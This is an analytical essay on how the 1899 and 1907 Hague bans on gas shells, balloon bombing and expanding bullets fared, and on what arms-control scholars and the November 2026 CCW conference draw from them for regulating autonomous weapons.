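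Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint mainly to what armies had learned since 1915. At Ypres nobody knew what gas could do, and both sides badly wanted a way out of the trenches. By 1939 commanders knew that gas rarely decided a battle against troops with masks, and that using it would mainly provoke retaliation in kind. Even Britain's plans for a German invasion reserved gas for ports in enemy hands, where dock workers would have no protection, because planners expected explosive bombs to work better against troops on the beaches. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, out of the hands of junior commanders. Scharre and Lamberth regard the 1925 protocol as useful but not decisive, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that "no gas" was a limit simple enough for enemies to agree on without negotiating.

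Later cases partly support the emphasis on retaliation. Egypt used chemical weapons in the civil war in North Yemen in the 1960s, and the Syrian government used them in its own civil war, often against civilians without protective equipment. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s fits less well, because Scharre and Lamberth report that both sides used gas extensively. Neither the prospect of retaliation in kind nor the 1925 protocol prevented this.

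The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, as well as to use them. It also obliges states to destroy the chemical weapons they have, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verifies the destruction. The experts in Washington had thought controls on production impossible because so many poisonous chemicals have peaceful uses. Committees of the League of Nations later worked out a solution, the general purpose criterion, which first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s. Under this principle, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. The 1899 declaration also depended on purpose, but it allowed gas shells that had a second purpose.

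Verification has worked much better for the chemical weapons that governments declare than for those they hide. By 2022 states had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, but that figure excludes any they kept secret, and Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Five years without bombs from balloons

The balloon ban had a different basis, the delegates' concern about aim. Nobody could drop a bomb accurately from the balloons of 1899, so it might hit people who had no connection with the fighting, and the attacker would gain nothing. The ban could not be justified by the test of unnecessary suffering, because a bomb dropped from a balloon wounds a man no more cruelly than a shell from a gun.

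The military sub-commission first voted for a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. Captain Crozier, the American delegate who had criticised the ban on expanding bullets, then persuaded the full commission to limit the balloon ban to five years. The states wanted to be free to decide again if someone invented an airship that could bomb accurately, because the reason for the ban would then disappear. A temporary ban also partly answered Mahan's complaint about voting in ignorance, since it restrained the weapon while its effects were unknown and let the states reconsider later.

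The ban, as printed in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, covers bombing from balloons and by "other new methods of a similar nature". This wording was broad enough to include the aeroplane, which first flew in 1903. But the ban ended for all its parties on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, and Britain had never joined it.

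Sources disagree about whether the United States ratified the balloon declaration. The Dutch record lists it as having signed but not ratified. *The Hague Conventions and Arms Control*, however, cites the declaration from the US Statutes at Large, the official collection that then included ratified treaties, and notes that the United States stayed out of the other two declarations. The citation is good evidence that the United States did ratify and that the Dutch record is incomplete. Whether it ratified had no practical effect, because the ban expired before the United States fought a war with another party to the declaration.

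At the second Hague conference, in 1907, states agreed to renew the balloon ban. The *Declaration (XIV) Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) was to last until the close of a third peace conference. Britain now supported the ban because aircraft threatened to undo the protection its navy provided. But some powers were beginning to see what they might gain from the weapon, and France, Germany and Italy, which were ahead in aeronautics, opposed the ban.

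The table compares the positions of the main First World War belligerents under the two declarations. The gas entries follow the Dutch record, and the balloon entries follow the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

| State | Gas declaration (1899) | Balloon renewal (1907) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Party from 1900 | Did not sign |
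| Austria-Hungary | Party from 1900 | Signed, did not ratify |
| Turkey | Party from 1907 | Signed, did not ratify |
| France | Party from 1900 | Did not sign |
| Russia | Party from 1900 | Did not sign |
| Britain | Party from 1907 | Party from 1909 |
| Belgium | Party from 1900 | Party from 1910 |
| Serbia | Party from 1901 | Did not sign |
| Japan | Party from 1900 | Did not sign |
| Italy (at war from 1915) | Party from 1900 | Did not sign |
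| United States (at war from 1917) | Did not join | Party from 1909 |

Of the states at war in 1914, only Britain and Belgium had accepted the renewal. It applied only in wars between parties, and they were on the same side, so it did not restrain either of them. The third peace conference never met, so the renewal never expired, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* still lists it as in force. Britain and the United States were parties throughout the Second World War, but the renewal did not apply to their bombing of Germany and Japan, which had never joined.

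### Air raids and undefended towns

The 1907 conference also changed the regulations on land war, and this change had more effect than the renewal. The regulations forbade the bombardment of undefended towns, villages and buildings, and the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover attack from the air. Unlike the balloon declaration, this rule accepted that aircraft would drop bombs and limited only where they could do so.

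The limit was hard to apply because "undefended" suits a town that an army outside could simply enter much better than a city far behind the front. An airman cannot occupy such a city, and a few anti-aircraft guns arguably make it defended. In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a body of legal scholars, tried another standard, under which air warfare was permissible if it put civilians in no greater danger than war on land or at sea. That November, in the war between Italy and Turkey over Libya, an Italian airman carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. The balloon ban bound neither country, since the 1899 declaration had expired, Italy had not signed the renewal and Turkey had not ratified it.

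In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany did this "despite the 1899 and 1907 Hague prohibitions". This is wrong about the balloon declarations, because the first had expired nine years before the war and Germany had never joined the second. Critics of the raids have to rely on the rule about undefended places, or on a general duty to spare civilians. The bombs were so inaccurate that this criticism has force, but it differs from accusing Germany of breaking a ban on the weapon.

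The distinction affects how the balloon ban counts as a precedent. Armies evaded and then broke the gas declaration while it was in force. The balloon declaration held for its five years but was never seriously tested, and the states with the most promising aircraft then declined to renew it.

After the war governments again tried to regulate bombing. The air rules that jurists drafted in 1923 would have allowed explosive bullets against aircraft. They would also have forbidden bombing meant to terrorise civilians and limited attacks to military targets. A crew that could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately would have had to hold back. Near the front, however, it could have attacked if the concentration of troops was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Scharre and Lamberth consider these rules too complicated to work in war, particularly since factories,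 railway stations and ports stood in or near cities.

When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw and argued that the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities, a defence as literal as the one about gas cylinders. Britain and Germany held back longer from deliberately attacking each other's cities. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides later attacked civilians deliberately.

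The 1923 rules never became a treaty, but they had some lasting influence. The League of Nations drew on them when it condemned the bombing of civilians in Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not formally agree on a set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol restricts what aircraft may attack and how, but it does not ban bombing from the air.

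## What arms-control writers conclude for autonomous weapons and AI

Scharre and Lamberth derive a model from their comparison of past limits on weapons and apply it to military AI. They regard the decades around 1900 as the closest historical parallel to the present, because governments were trying to control several products of industrial technology at once. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen different years between 1874 and 1938. Not all of the meetings produced agreements, and some agreements failed in war.

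### Desirability and feasibility

In their model, a limit succeeds if it actually restrains how states develop, build, deploy or use a weapon. Success depends on how much states want the limit (its desirability) and whether they can make it work (its feasibility).

Desirability is a government's estimate of a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people find it. People may find a weapon horrible because of the wounds it causes, because it kills civilians, or because it threatens the political order or the balance between rivals. Military value usually counts for most. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, but the states that own them keep them because no other weapon gives the same advantage. Even so, states sometimes give up useful weapons. Most have renounced gas, although the threat of it forces enemy soldiers into masks, in which they see, breathe and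 shoot badly.

Feasibility has four parts:

- States must know exactly what the agreement forbids.
- Their armed forces must be able to obey it under war conditions. Navies found that they could not keep to the limits on submarine attacks.
- Each state must have some way to check on the others, through inspectors, its own intelligence services or plain observation.
- The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances.

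The four bans fit this model, but their outcomes are easier to explain with it than they would have been to predict. In 1899 most governments expected little from gas shells, and nearly all the great powers soon accepted the ban on them. Anyone applying the model then would probably have expected that ban to last and worried more about the ban on expanding bullets, which Britain valued. Scharre and Lamberth recognise this difficulty when they point out that nobody knows the value or the horror of a new weapon until armies use it.

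Some arms-control writers argue that complete bans last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and they count the ban on explosive bullets as complete. However, the narrower rule against using exploding bullets on people has survived better than the rest of that ban.

Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, is more hopeful about partial limits, finding that states can reject a ban on a weapon and still accept rules on its use. His six criteria are the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary field medicine can treat the wounds it causes, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Effectiveness includes the ability to attack enemies who were previously out of reach, as aircraft can. He cites the short life of the balloon ban as evidence that states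 seldom give up this ability. His medical criterion works less well for expanding bullets, which states banned even though the wounds were a more severe form of a familiar kind.

Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, is more pessimistic about outright bans. She combines her own criteria with Watts's into a list of twelve and applies it to autonomous weapons. Only one criterion, pressure from campaign groups, favours a ban in her view, and the others are irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. She thinks autonomous weapons have more in common than blinding lasers do with crossbows and submarines, which rulers tried and failed to ban. But she thinks states may still regulate weapons they will not ban.

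### From "no gas" to "no AI"

Scharre and Lamberth think that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas". Soldiers on both sides can recognise gas, but AI has no agreed boundary, and armies will use much of it for tasks such as predicting when an engine needs maintenance. Scharre and Lamberth compare a "no AI" rule to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left governments arguing about whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Those governments did agree to limit particular products of industrial chemistry, so they consider narrow bans on particular military uses of AI more promising.

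They also advise that a ban on a new weapon should refer to the weapon's purpose, because nobody can foresee its technical details. Their example is a 1995 protocol to the CCW against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The 1868 and 1899 texts support this advice, since later weapons made the 400-gram limit obsolete and German troops got around the word "projectiles" by releasing gas from cylinders. But the gas declaration's "sole object" test was also about purpose, and German designers got around it by adding splinters to gas shells. A ban based on purpose therefore needs to cover weapons with more than one purpose, as the laser protocol does in a passage Crootof quotes, which covers weapons with blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

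Checking compliance is harder with software than with bullets or gas. A missile that chooses its own target may look exactly like one that does not. Scharre and Lamberth discuss several ways around this:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could install another version after they left, and the inspection might reveal weaknesses to a rival.
- States could agree on behaviour that others can see, such as how an unmanned warship approaches other vessels. This would not work for AI in nuclear command, which outsiders cannot observe.
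- They could restrict the specialised chips that AI needs, provided that only a few manufacturers can make them.
- They could limit physical features that are easy to see and slow to change. A treaty might ban all small armed drones, including those under human control, because nobody can tell from the outside which ones choose their own targets.

The 1868 weight limit was a rule of this last kind, and anyone could check it with a pair of scales. But it also covered ammunition that nobody had considered cruel, and armies ignored it once they wanted that ammunition. A ban on all small armed drones would probably meet the same resistance from the start, since many armies already rely on them.

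### Early bans as material for later law

The four bans look more successful when judged as material for later law as well as direct restraints on weapons. A new weapon has no victims yet, so those who want to ban it must compare it to something that people already condemn, and an existing ban makes the comparison easier. Opponents of expanding bullets relied on the St Petersburg Declaration in this way in 1899. The 1925 protocol corrected the wording of the failed gas declaration. Even the balloon ban began a series of attempts to regulate bombing that led, through the 1907 and 1923 rules, to the 1977 protocol. By the same reasoning, talks on autonomous weapons that produce no treaty may still produce definitions that a later treaty can use.

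The history of gas supports this argument best, though Germany's defence of the Ypres attack shows that an early ban can also help states justify evasion. The argument is weaker for bombing, because aircraft had destroyed whole cities by 1977 and governments might well have agreed on rules by then even without the balloon ban. An argument that allows a ban seventy or eighty years to show results is also hard to refute.

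Supporters of early regulation add that states rarely lift restrictions on a weapon once they have adopted them. Recent withdrawals make this less certain. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Lithuania left the treaty against cluster munitions in March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms-control treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, citing the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both treaties still bind their remaining members.

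### Two sceptical readings

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen calls the 1899 ban on expanding bullets a precedent for prohibition that is "fragile without enforcement", because colonial powers applied it only to wars among Europeans and nobody could make them apply it more widely. She contrasts it with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which combined a strong taboo with inspectors.

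The record supports her only in part. The governments that wrote the 1899 ban left most colonial wars out of it, so better enforcement would not have protected the people who fought in them. In wars between its parties, the ban has largely held without any inspectors, while Syria used chemical weapons even after joining a convention that had inspectors.

Her concern about verification applies more strongly to AI than to bullets. Anyone can examine a captured dum-dum cartridge as evidence, but she observes that algorithms leave few physical traces. She adds that states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, that civilian software can serve military purposes, and that the major powers fear falling behind one another. She also thinks bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power, as happened with aircraft. Even so, she wants governments to act before a catastrophe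 forces them to.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman oppose an early ban because they expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. They imagine an armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry. At first it only points out a threat, and a soldier decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier stops it, and the next needs permission only when it calculates that firing would harm more than a set number of civilians. The army has a reason to take each step because the enemy can jam the radio link, and no step is an obvious place for a ban to begin. Some defensive systems, such as the Phalanx guns on American warships, can already attack incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision.

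Anderson and Waxman also argue that machines may one day spare civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers would have killed. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring. They still favour legal reviews of each new weapon and common standards that develop along with the technology. They consider the historical record mixed, since the ban on gas largely survived but bans on submarines and military aircraft gave way to rules on their use.

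The five-year limit on the balloon ban reflected a similar hope that better weapons would do less harm. Aircraft became powerful long before they became accurate, and the rules on their use did not protect cities in the Second World War. This is a poor record for the kind of regulation Anderson and Waxman prefer, but it does not show that a ban would have worked, since the states with the best aircraft refused to renew the balloon ban. The older cases do less to answer their argument about small steps. A government could decide not to buy gas shells or dum-dums, but it may acquire autonomy gradually, through improvements to weapons it already owns.

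### Why campaigners prefer the blinding-laser ban

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often use the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as their model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a memorandum to CCW delegates, recounts how states banned these weapons while they were still in development. According to Crootof, no state has ever used one in war. The ban did not cover other uses of lasers, so armies could still use them for aiming and measuring distance, and surgeons for correcting eyesight.

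None of the four older bans is as convenient a precedent. The bullet bans largely held, but both kinds of bullet were already in use when states prohibited them. The gas ban came before the weapon but failed in the First World War.

Of the four declarations, the expired ban on balloon bombing has the reasoning closest to the case against autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon wounds people with ordinary bullets or explosives, and critics object partly that it may choose the wrong people, as the delegates of 1899 objected to bombs that nobody could aim. Critics also argue that a machine should never make the decision to kill, an objection with no counterpart in the balloon debate. To support it, Human Rights Watch cites the Martens Clause, also from the 1899 conference, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no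 treaty covers their case.

Timing helped the laser ban. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, many governments dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction until the mid-1990s, when the weapons were nearly ready for sale. The post argues that states are most likely to agree on a ban at this stage, when a weapon is clearly coming but has not yet reached the battlefield. Some autonomous weapons are already past this stage. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but the ICRC now calls autonomous weapons "already a reality".

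Human Rights Watch concedes that the comparison with blinding lasers is imperfect. Those lasers were one kind of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. It concludes that these differences make a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof replies that the same differences make states unwilling to agree to one. Her argument is more convincing, because a strong reason to want a ban does not make a government more likely to accept it. The laser ban restricted armies little, since they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or even to kill him.

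An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, adds that blinding lasers were easy to define and their use was easy to prove afterwards. It describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that an army can add to many weapons and then conceal. A critic writing for Just Security argues that the laser ban rested partly on the claim that nobody recovers from blindness, which medical advances are weakening. A case against autonomous weapons based on the mistakes of present software could become outdated in the same way.

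### The Red Cross proposal

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the CCW review conference of November 2026, the ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but with limits on their targets and on where, for how long and at what scale an army could use them.

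By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, states should not find it hard to give up unpredictable weapons, since a commander has little use for a weapon whose effects he cannot foresee. But a ban would be hard to define clearly, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and a government will presumably maintain that its own are predictable enough. Captain Crozier's proposed rule against excessive injury had the same problem in 1899. Outsiders would also have trouble checking how predictable a weapon is, because the best evidence comes from its owner's tests.

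A rule against autonomous weapons that target people is much clearer, and almost as simple as "no gas". It would also resemble the present rule on exploding bullets, which armies may fire at equipment but not at people. But it would revive the old dispute over whether to judge a weapon by its design or its effect. A drone designed to attack trucks will also kill drivers, and states would have to decide whether that counts as targeting people. If a drone killed a soldier on foot, video of the attack might not show whether a remote operator had chosen him.

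This clearer rule would also require armies to give up more. Infantry are among the most common targets in war, and an army whose radio links the enemy can jam has a strong reason to let its drones attack them without an operator. Because the technology is cheap and widespread, many states would have to comply. The limits on other autonomous weapons would be easier to accept, but they are detailed rules on use, like the 1923 air rules that Scharre and Lamberth thought too complicated for war.

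### The CCW conference of November 2026

Political support for new rules had grown before the conference. Creutz (2026) reports in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that 42 states declared a "need for urgent action" in September 2025, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, expected 2026 to be decisive. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

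The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which marked it as not agreed. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority then replaced the word "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by about 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force undecided.

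In 1899 a majority could adopt a ban over a minority's objections. Had consensus been required, either Britain or the United States could have blocked the declaration on expanding bullets. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons must now pursue them outside the CCW, where a majority could again proceed without the states that object.

Such a treaty might have to begin without Russia and the United States. Crootof, quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, doubts that a ban counts as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The ban on expanding bullets is a partial exception, because it pressured Britain before Britain had signed. But the renewed balloon ban did nothing to restrain Germany and France, which expected to gain from aircraft and stayed out. So far, Russia and the United States have treated autonomous weapons more the way Germany and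 France treated aircraft than the way Britain came to treat expanding bullets.
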